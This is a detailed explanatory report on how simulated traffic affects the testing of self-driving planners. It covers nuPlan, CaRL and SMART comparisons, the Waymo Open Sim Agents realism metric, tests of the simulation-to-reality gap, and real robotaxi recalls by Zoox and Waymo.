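More training didn't help. Distelzweig and colleagues tested intermediate versions of the policy from a training run of 100 billion steps. Among its own copies, the policy's collision rate stayed near zero throughout. Among IDM cars, the rate stayed about ten times higher and didn't steadily improve, which tests among copies alone would not have shown. A more elaborate reward, with extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even larger gap between the two settings.

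Gigaflow remains an exception, since its policy did well in three outside simulators. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its random reward weights. That may be part of the answer, but Sisask and colleagues also used random weights, and their policies fell far short. They also used smaller networks, much less experience and different maps. Gigaflow's simulator is closed-source, so outside researchers can't easily remove one ingredient at a time to see which matters.

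### Replacing the traffic in nuPlan

Hagedorn and colleagues asked a related question about policies that other teams had already trained. They took published planners for nuPlan and replaced the IDM cars around them with SMART cars, without changing the planners, starting scenes or scoring. The abstract mentions 14 planners, but the results table lists 13 and a recorded human drive, which is presumably the fourteenth.

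They used 1,090 ordinary scenarios and 280 hard ones. The hard set contains the 20 scenarios of each type in which the PDM planner (in full, PDM-Closed) had scored lowest. The table shows the average change in score, in points out of 100, when SMART replaced the IDM:

| Type of planner | Number tested | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
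| Hybrid of learning and rules | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Recorded human drive | – | −4 | −5 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because IDM cars are passive, leave large gaps and yield early. From the averages, they also infer that rules keep a planner steady in simple traffic but are too rigid for difficult negotiations, where planners that learned from people lose fewer points. This pattern is tentative because the comparison includes only two rule-based planners, one of which lost nothing on the ordinary set and 7 points on the hard one.

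The recorded human drive lost as many points as the typical planner, even though it is a fixed path and can't have learned to take advantage of the IDM. Its score fell because SMART cars move differently from IDM cars and the path could not adapt to them. A planner might lose a few points for similar reasons without having depended on any flaw. Also, the imitation-learned planners copied recorded people rather than IDM cars, although their developers may have favoured designs that did well on nuPlan's IDM benchmark.

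Some scores rose among SMART cars. In lane changes, ten of the 13 planners improved, mostly by less than 5 points. Many also did better when starting a right turn or driving through a pick-up and drop-off area. The largest gain in these areas was 12 points, for a planner that uses the IDM. When an IDM planner drives among IDM cars, none of them accounts for vehicles in the next lane, so merging cars seem to appear suddenly. SMART cars respond to the ego vehicle earlier and make room. A flaw in simulated traffic can therefore make a planner look worse as well as better.

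Scores fell most in situations that seem routine, such as following a long vehicle or standing in a queue. CaRL lost about 11 points behind long vehicles and 10 in stationary traffic, but gained more than 6 when waiting for pedestrians to cross. The planners may have relied on the smooth, predictable way IDM cars follow one another. SMART cars may also behave oddly in queues, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

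### CaRL in dense traffic

CaRL was the best planner in Hagedorn and colleagues' comparison. It scored 90 on the ordinary scenarios with SMART traffic and 82 on the hard ones, 8 points ahead of the runner-up. They report that CaRL trained among IDM cars, which makes it the most direct test of whether a policy comes to depend on its training traffic.

The most striking result comes from a smaller experiment with 30 difficult lane changes, ten each in light, medium and dense traffic. These scenarios start from real scenes, to which their designers added extra cars. Scores are shown with IDM traffic first and SMART traffic second:

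| Planner | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| DTPP (hybrid) | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

In dense traffic, CaRL fell from 66 to 29. Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that CaRL is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. In one scenario they illustrate, CaRL has to cross several lanes and suddenly changes lanes inside a junction, where a SMART car hits it.

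This number is weak evidence because each density has only ten scenarios, so four that go from a good score to zero could account for the whole fall. CaRL's results with IDM traffic also rise from 38 in medium traffic to 66 in dense traffic, which is hard to explain except by the particular scenes in each group.

The task may also have been unreasonable. Hagedorn and colleagues say that lane changes in dense SMART traffic were often infeasible and the task was "near-impossible". PDM-Closed scored higher than CaRL in these scenes, but it cannot change lanes, so it could not attempt a bad merge. A policy that crashes while trying an impossible lane change has made a serious mistake by not giving up, but that is different from exploiting passive drivers.

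Some planners that learned from human recordings fell even further than CaRL. PlanCNN and GC-PGP both dropped from 61 to 0. Training in IDM traffic can't explain those drops. CaRL may still have learned to depend on IDM cars, but showing that would require comparing it with a second version trained the same way among SMART cars. Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL in SMART traffic as a next step.

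CaRL, however, gained 6 points in light traffic and 11 in medium traffic when SMART replaced the IDM, so what it had learned among IDM cars was still useful when other drivers began to respond. Jaeger and colleagues, who developed CaRL, say that transfer from simulation to the road still has to be demonstrated.

### Is SMART traffic a better test?

All of these conclusions depend on SMART being closer to real traffic than the IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues offer some evidence that it is. Over eight seconds, SMART cars ended up on average 0.75 metres from the recorded paths, while IDM cars were 9.6 metres away, and SMART's realism score was 0.76 against 0.62. But these figures measure how well SMART reproduces ordinary recorded driving, so they don't show how a person would respond to CaRL's sudden lane change inside a junction. Schofield and colleagues found that a traffic model with a high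 realism score may still be a poor environment for training a policy.

Different learned traffic models can move a planner's score in opposite directions. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model, and the Diffusion Planner's score on the hard scenarios rose from 68.8 to 75.7. When Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART traffic instead, the same planner's score fell from 68 to 63. Its scores among IDM cars were nearly the same in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the replacement traffic rather than the test procedure. For the planner that uses the IDM, learned traffic lowered the score in both studies, from 62 to 57 in one and to 55 in the other.

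They also criticise the IDM for nearly opposite reasons. Hagedorn and colleagues find its cars too passive, while *nuPlan-R* shows an IDM car forcing its way through a junction where a person would yield. Both can be right, because a car that ignores vehicles outside its lane will seem timid in some scenes and aggressive in others. If the diffusion-controlled cars yield more often, that could explain why the Diffusion Planner did better among them. The planner and these cars also both use diffusion models. The planner may benefit from that similarity, much as the self-play policy did best among its own copies.

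## How is a simulator checked against reality, and what do the checks miss?

Developers can check a simulator by comparing its road users with recordings of real ones. They can also run the same driving system through matching situations in simulation and in the real world to see whether it behaves the same way.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The main public comparison with recordings is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), the source of the realism scores in earlier sections. Montali, Lambert and colleagues introduced it in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) because researchers had no agreed way to judge simulated traffic. Simple measures don't work well. A low collision rate doesn't show realism, because cars that never move have no collisions. Measuring distance from the recorded path, like open-loop testing, penalises natural alternatives to that path.

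In each test scenario, the entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It then simulates the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Entrants run the simulations on their own computers and upload the simulated paths for about 44,500 scenarios. They must keep the model that drives the ego vehicle separate from the model that moves everyone else, so that a developer could later put a different driving policy into the same traffic.

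### How the realism score works

Ideally, the score would compare everything simulated drivers might do in a situation with everything real drivers might do. But each recorded situation happened only once, so WOSAC has the model simulate it 32 times. The score measures how probable the recorded outcome is, based on those simulations.

The scoring program does this separately for several measurements. In the 2023 version there were nine:

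| Group | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Motion | speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | distance to the nearest object, time to collision, whether a collision happened |
| Road | distance to the road edge, whether the road user left the road |

For each road user, the program sorts the simulated values into the bins of a histogram. With 32 simulations of 80 steps each, it has 2,560 simulated speeds for a single van. It then looks up what share of them fall into the same bin as the van's recorded speed at each step, and takes the geometric mean of those shares:

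likelihood = exp[ (1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same bin as xₜ, and T is the number of steps.

Suppose a recorded van drives at 12 m/s for four seconds, brakes briefly as a car merges ahead, and continues at 8 m/s for the other four. If the two speeds fall into different bins, and we ignore the short braking phase, four models of the van would receive these speed likelihoods:

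| What the simulated van does | Time at 12 m/s | Time at 8 m/s | Speed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at the recorded moment in every simulation | 50% | 50% | √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50 |
| Brakes two seconds late in every simulation | 75% | 25% | √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43 |
| Brakes at the recorded moment in one simulation out of five | 90% | 10% | √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30 |
| Never brakes | 100% | 0% | close to 0 |

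Even a perfect copy of the recording gets only 0.50 here, because the histogram combines all eight seconds. Montali and colleagues combined them so that a model would not have to reproduce each movement at exactly the recorded moment. The drawback is that braking two seconds late would barely lower the van's score on this measurement or change its acceleration histogram. If the delay led to a near miss or a crash, only the interaction measurements would show it.

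Collisions and road departures are yes-or-no measurements. If the recorded van hit nothing and the simulated van crashes in 2 of 32 simulations, the collision likelihood, meaning the estimated probability of the recorded outcome, is about 30/32, or 0.94.

Finally, the program takes a weighted average of the measurements and averages the result over all scenarios. In 2023, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other measurement. Cars that continued at their last recorded speed scored 0.287, and the winning entry, MVTE, scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recordings scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical upper limit.

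The 2025 rules add a measurement for running red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboard.

### The leading result

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the highest published score, 0.7867, for a fine-tuned version of SMART. This exceeds the 2023 upper limit because the scoring changed. With the 2025 weights, MVTE's score rises from 0.645 to 0.747 for the same simulated traffic. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless they have been recalculated.

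Even recalculated scores need to be compared with care. Older entries had no red-light measurement, so Ahmadi and colleagues assumed a perfect red-light result for every model in their comparison. They give TrafficBots V1.5 a score of 0.7167, whereas *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives it 0.6988. The two sources agree exactly on its motion and interaction scores and differ only on the road measurements, so the red-light assumption probably explains the gap. The 0.018 gap is about 30 times RLFTSim's lead over the runner-up, TrajTok, which scored 0.7861.

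RLFTSim also trains on the realism score itself. Ahmadi and colleagues generate several simulations of a scenario and recalculate the score with each one left out. A simulation earns a positive reward if leaving it out lowers the score. Reinforcement learning then makes similar behaviour more likely. On a separate set of recordings, this raised the score from 0.7804 to 0.7830.

The gain is small but larger than the measurement error of about 0.0003. But once developers train on a score, a higher score is weaker evidence of realism, because the model may have learned to do well on these particular histograms. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses in the metric, rather than almost fully realistic traffic, may partly explain why scores have recently levelled off.

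### Resemblance, diversity and crashes

Critics of WOSAC argue that it rewards resemblance to recordings more than diversity or sensible reactions. The evidence on diversity is mixed. Montali and colleagues tested two versions of a model called Wayformer, one that produced 32 different futures for each scene and one that repeated its most probable future 32 times. The varied version scored 11% better, because a model that always predicts the same future gets a very low likelihood whenever the recorded driver did something else.

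Rare outcomes are different. Suppose that one in every 100 scenes of a certain kind ends in a crash, and that each scene has a single road user. A faithful model would simulate a crash 1% of the time. Its average collision likelihood would be

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980.

A model that never simulates a crash would get

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990.

The less faithful model wins because the score averages likelihoods across scenarios, so 99 perfect results outweigh one complete miss. If it averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods instead, the faithful model would win.

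Several teams in the 2023 competition designed their models to avoid collisions. One searched for combinations of paths that did not cross, and another discarded any simulated future with a crash and generated a new one. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove realistic behaviour, such as distracted drivers' mistakes. Discarding crashes could also remove those the ego vehicle caused, which would make a bad driving policy look safe.

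Simulated drivers can score higher on realism and still crash more often than lower-scoring ones. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, even though it collided more often than the self-play policies. Self-play without human data scored 0.68, and adding a little human data raised this to 0.725. Ahmadi and colleagues found a similar conflict. When they rewarded SMART only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, its realism score fell slightly, from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

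The score measures similarity to people, not safety, so neither result is a fault in it. But a developer testing a driving policy in this traffic needs to know both how human it looks and how often the simulated drivers cause crashes that people would have avoided. WOSAC also scores only some of the road users in each scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore adds a second evaluation that counts collisions, road departures and traffic violations among all moving road users.

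### Does the score measure reactions?

Replanning more often lets a simulated driver respond sooner to a sudden swerve, but in the 2023 tests Wayformer's score dropped from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice. Wayformer had learned from recordings without driving in simulation, which left it prone to covariate shift. The third-placed model replanned only once every two seconds.

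A simulator that reacts quickly can still score well. MVTE replanned at every step and won. It was also the only entry trained in closed loop, which probably taught it to correct its own errors.

A bigger limitation is that the entrant controls the ego vehicle as well as the traffic. The two models must be separate, but the same team can train them on the same recordings, so both may be fitted to the same smooth interactions. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing simulated traffic with driving policies that the entrant has never seen. Distelzweig and colleagues used the WOSAC score to measure the realism of their driving policies, with one policy controlling every road user in a scene. This tests whether copies of one policy together move like human traffic, but not how such traffic would respond to a vehicle driven by a different policy.

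### Taking the ego vehicle out of the model's control

Schofield and colleagues tested this directly. They simulated each scenario 32 times in each of two setups. In the first, the traffic model controlled everyone. In the second, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path and the model controlled everyone else. This is how they found the collision described earlier, in which a car controlled by TrafficBots V1.5 hit the ego vehicle, which had stopped for a yellow light.

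They compared the realism scores of the two runs. If a scenario scored 0.70 when the model controlled everybody and 0.62 when the ego vehicle followed its real path, the drop would be 0.08. They called the simulation "confused" when the drop exceeded a threshold, mainly 0.05, which was the difference between TrafficBots V1.5 and the leading model on the WOSAC leaderboard at the time.

In the second run, the ego vehicle's path matches the recording perfectly, which raises the score and can hide worse behaviour by the other agents. Schofield and colleagues therefore also calculated the drop without scoring the ego vehicle. That calculation can miss a crash between the ego vehicle and a simulated car, so they counted a scenario as confused if the drop exceeded the threshold in either calculation.

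They also changed which road users they scored. WOSAC's standard set sometimes leaves out people who matter to the ego vehicle, such as a driver it has to yield to. Using labels from earlier research, Schofield and colleagues added the road users whose presence affected the ego vehicle's behaviour. They tested TrafficBots V1.5 on 4,393 scenarios, a tenth of the validation recordings. The table gives the share that were confused, including results for a lower threshold of 0.035, which was one standard deviation of the scores on the leaderboard:

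| Road users scored | Drop above 0.05 | Drop above 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| WOSAC's standard set | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Those who affected the ego vehicle | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| Both sets together | 24.8% | 29.5% |

The simulation was therefore confused in about a quarter of scenarios when both sets were scored. When the model no longer controlled the ego vehicle, scores shifted most for the road users who mattered most to it, by an average of 0.042, compared with 0.025 for the standard set.

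When the ego vehicle followed its real path, the realism score for other road users' behaviour rose by more than 0.05 in 10.9% of scenarios. Schofield and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been driving the ego vehicle badly and disturbing the traffic around it.

A simulated car could lower the score without hitting anything, by following another car too closely or slowing down in an unusual way, so "confused" doesn't mean that a crash happened. The researchers also didn't train a driving policy in this traffic, so they didn't test whether the traffic would teach a policy not to stop at yellow lights.

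They then compared three traffic models, using the standard set of road users and the 0.05 threshold:

| Traffic model | Realism score | Confused scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a better realism score than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often, so a developer choosing between them by that score alone would pick the one that performs worse with an outside driver. But SMART had the best score and was almost never confused. The realism score doesn't measure this weakness, and a high score doesn't imply it. SMART's result also suggests that chance differences between two sets of 32 simulations rarely cause a drop of 0.05.

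Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. TrafficBots and GUMP learned by running simulations in which they controlled everybody, whereas SMART learned to predict the next movement from recorded ones. They propose a training change called control dropout to make models like TrafficBots and GUMP less sensitive. RLFTSim trains SMART further in simulations that the model fully controls, so it would be useful to repeat this test on the resulting model.

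The test is also fairly easy because the ego vehicle repeated what the recorded car did, and the recording shows how the drivers around it responded. A model that passes can handle an ego vehicle that drives like the recorded car. But a new driving policy might creep forward, stop and then switch plans, and the recording would contain no response to compare with the simulation.

### The same car in simulation and in reality

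Paired tests compare what a driving system does in simulation with what it does in the same situation outside it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small remote-controlled car on indoor tracks. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of up to five metres. They built a virtual copy of the car and the tracks, and used four test modes:

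| Test mode | Vehicle | What the driving system sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | simulated | simulated sensor data |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated sensor data |
| Mixed reality | real | real sensor data with virtual objects added |
| Real world | real | real sensor data |

In the two middle modes, cameras around the track measured the real car's position 100 times a second, and the simulator moved the virtual car to match. The driving system could then steer a real car around an obstacle that existed only in its sensor data.

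The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images into steering and throttle commands. It had learned from about 180,000 images based on real laps. The modular system used separate programs to detect obstacles from depth data, plan a path and control the car.

Each system had to stay in its lane and avoid two stationary obstacles. In the easy layout, both obstacles stood on straight sections where the car could see them early. The hard layout had one on a bend and another just after it. A third layout used a different room, with a new track and an unfamiliar background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane:

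| System and layout | Real world | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
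| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation predicted that the end-to-end system would fail on the hard layout, where the real car succeeded every time. It also missed every real failure, including all three in the new room. A developer who relied on it would have tried to fix a problem the real car didn't have and overlooked two real ones.

The simulated and real results agreed in three of the six rows, and in all three the real car never failed. A tester could therefore raise the overall agreement from 50% to 90% by adding more easy layouts, without making the simulator any better at predicting failures.

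### Why the simulated car behaved differently

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the cars' paths using the Fréchet distance. If two people walked along the two paths, each free to change speed but not to turn back, this would be the length of the shortest leash that could connect them all the way. For the end-to-end system on the hard layout, the distance between the simulated and real paths was 3.25 metres, on a track that fitted into a four-metre square. With mixed reality, it was 0.30 metres.

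Using a real vehicle with simulated sensor data didn't help in this case, and the distance was slightly larger, at 3.55 metres. The simulated car's physics were inaccurate; its turning radius to the left, for example, was 45% too small. But the false failures continued after a real car replaced the simulated one, so they must have come mainly from the simulated sensor data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, simulated pictures of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93.

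The researchers could check the cause more directly for the modular system by repeating the hard layout and giving the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated car did, and the distance between their paths shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The real car's earlier failures had come from detecting obstacles too late, an error that the simulator's clean depth data had hidden.

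This is good evidence about why these two systems failed, but there were few runs, and a full-sized car has different sensors, suspension and weight. The simulator's graphics were also not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues say these conditions may have exaggerated the gap, though they expect similar problems of a different size with industrial simulators and full-sized cars.

More importantly for simulated traffic, nothing else on the track moved. The experiment tested sensors, physics and driving software, but it included no drivers who might refuse to yield or pedestrians who might turn back. Mixed reality matched the real results very closely under these conditions, but this doesn't show that it would do so at a busy junction.

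### Realism claims by developers

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims near-perfect realism for its own simulator. A single realism figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company compared and how it chose the situations.

An agreement figure based on position could be high for a truck that stays in its lane on an empty motorway, even if the simulator handled merging badly. Suppose 990 of a truck's 1,000 paired runs are uneventful and match perfectly. If the simulator gets the other ten, all emergencies, wrong, overall agreement is still 99%. To judge the claim, an outside reviewer would need results for each type of situation, including how many real failures the simulator predicted and how many it missed.

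How the other road users moved in the simulated half of each pair would also matter. If they replayed their recorded paths, close agreement would be evidence about how well the simulator models the truck's sensors and physics, but very little evidence about whether it could predict how those drivers would respond to a different manoeuvre.

### When simulators disagree

Developers can also compare simulators with each other without new real-world driving. If a policy does well in one simulator and badly in another, at least one of them gives a wrong picture of how the policy would perform on the road.

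The choice of simulated traffic can even change which of two driving policies looks safer. In the experiment by Distelzweig and colleagues from the previous section, the self-play policy looked much safer than SMART among IDM cars, much less safe in log replay and about equally safe among SMART cars. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have reached any of the three conclusions.

Disagreement between results from different traffic models doesn't show which model is closest to real traffic. Realism scores don't settle the question, because they mostly reflect ordinary driving. Averaging the results doesn't solve the problem either, because there is no reason to expect the models' errors to cancel out.

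Distelzweig and colleagues argue that the simulated traffic around the car doesn't need to be perfect, since a robust policy should also cope with unexpected or flawed behaviour. This is a good reason to test in several kinds of traffic, because a policy that does well among timid, pushy and inattentive drivers is less likely to depend on the quirks of one traffic model. But a failure in one of these tests is hard to interpret. If no human would drive like the car that caused the crash, changing the policy to avoid that crash could make it needlessly cautious on real roads.

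### Situations without a recording

Checks against recordings reveal little about crashes because the recordings, like nuPlan's, contain so few. The scored parts of WOSAC's test scenarios total only about 99 hours. At average American crash rates, the recording car would probably not have crashed in that time.

WOSAC can therefore show that a model simulates too many crashes, but not whether those crashes are realistic. It also leaves out road users who appear after the first second, because entrants cannot predict them from the starting scene. For example, a child who later runs out from behind a parked van would not appear in the scored traffic. Montali and colleagues say that driving policies need to be careful around areas hidden from view and that a future version of the challenge should include road users who appear later.

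Paired tests can cover some rare events. With mixed reality, a tester can, without endangering anyone, put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car at night and check whether the car's software detects her and brakes in time. The sensors, brakes and tyres are real, but the pedestrian moves according to a script or a model. If she steps back when a real person would have frozen, the test has the same error as a full simulation.

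Neither kind of check captures how people would react to a manoeuvre that nobody has driven. WOSAC cannot compute a likelihood without recorded responses. A paired test on a closed track could include human drivers, but they would know they were taking part in an experiment and might be more patient than someone late for work.

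## What has come to light in real traffic?

Two American agencies publish much of what outsiders know about how self-driving cars fail on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the reports companies must file when they recall vehicles. These reports give the companies' own accounts, often within weeks of the event. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order a recall, but it independently investigates selected crashes and determines their probable cause, which can take more than a year.

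A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it usually carries out a recall by updating their software remotely or restricting where they drive, without taking them to a garage. The recall count includes every vehicle that ran the faulty software, though most of them may never have made a driving error.

In the recall reports and investigations that follow, nobody attributes a failure to simulated traffic. Any link to it is an inference.

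### Wrong predictions of other road users

A self-driving car uses software to predict what nearby road users will do next. This software is separate from the simulated road users in the developer's simulator. The developer may build both from the same recordings, so both can have the same mistakes, but a wrong prediction on the road doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong too.

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, was driving in Las Vegas when a car slowly approached its lane from the side. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided, but nobody was hurt.

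Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), described the prediction as "inaccurately confident". Confidence matters because the car plans around it. If the software gives the other driver a 60% chance of pulling out, it makes sense for the car to leave room for both outcomes. At 99%, the car may commit to a path that is safe only if the driver does pull out.

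Zoox mentions simulation only when describing what it did after the crash. Within two days, the company had used simulation and other analysis to confirm that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed driverless service in areas with lower maximum speeds. It then tested a software update in simulation and on cars with safety drivers, and had installed it on every vehicle by 17 April.

Zoox's simulator could therefore reproduce the fault once engineers knew what to look for, which is much easier than finding it beforehand. The other car only crept forward and stopped, so engineers could reproduce the crash by replaying its path. Finding the fault in advance would have required simulated drivers who start to pull out and then stop. Zoox didn't say in its report whether its simulator had any.

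An earlier Zoox recall concerned how other road users expected the robotaxi to behave. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) covers the filing, which followed two collisions. According to the chronology NHTSA published, in April 2024 a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco also hit a Zoox vehicle from behind.

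Some simulated traffic would hide this problem. A follower controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model almost never hits the car ahead, so needless braking in front of it reduces comfort but doesn't cause a crash. There is no public evidence that this happened at Zoox.

Wrong expectations also played a part in three older cases:

- In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone,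 and also criticised Uber's safety management.
- In March 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained that the software had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which the car could no longer see, while the rear section in front of it was slowing down. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles.
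- In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software misjudged where it would go. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

A simulator cannot reproduce the bus or the towed truck if it models every vehicle as one rigid box that drives in the direction it faces. One whose pedestrians only use crossings would not have exposed the gap in Uber's software. Simulators like these could plausibly let such faults survive testing, but the NTSB traced Uber's fault to the design of the driving software, and Cruise and Waymo described theirs as prediction errors.

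### School buses

Waymo's recalls since late 2025 involve situations that human drivers usually handle without much thought. Its cars run the same software, so one fault can appear across a fleet of thousands within weeks.

| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had retracted its stop arm | Software update |
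| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on where and when they drove |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | Pause in freeway driving, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Ban on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could ignore an officer's stop signal after losing sight of the officer | Software update |

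American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

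Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that the cars were passing more school buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Of all the recall reports, this one comes closest to describing a failure in modelling other people. Waymo tests its software in closed-loop simulation, but the August release reached the road despite whatever tests Waymo ran on it. The simulated buses may have behaved differently from real ones, the test scenarios may have contained too few buses, or the tests may not have penalised a car for leaving early. The report doesn't mention simulation, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

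The violations continued after the correction. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's updates were not working as intended. The district described a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

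At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road and sent the company's remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

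The car had behaved correctly until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after. A simulator with perfect buses and drivers would not have revealed this failure unless it also modelled mistakes by remote workers.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at a lower speed. The error was in the software's decision to continue, since the car had perceived the water well enough to slow down.

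As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the maps the same day and kept cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones over about five weeks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's list of 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put additional measures in place. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

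Waymo stopped freeway service again and began installing new software in June. The update was meant to help its cars recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down whenever they might be inside one. Waymo began restoring freeway service on 25 June.

By autumn, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, before the last three incidents.

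On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard", citing repeated incursions into zones with workers and equipment. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

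The software Waymo installed in June was not enough to keep its cars out of closed lanes in October. The company must have had some evidence that the update worked before returning to the freeways, but it hasn't published how much of that evidence came from simulation, test tracks or supervised driving.

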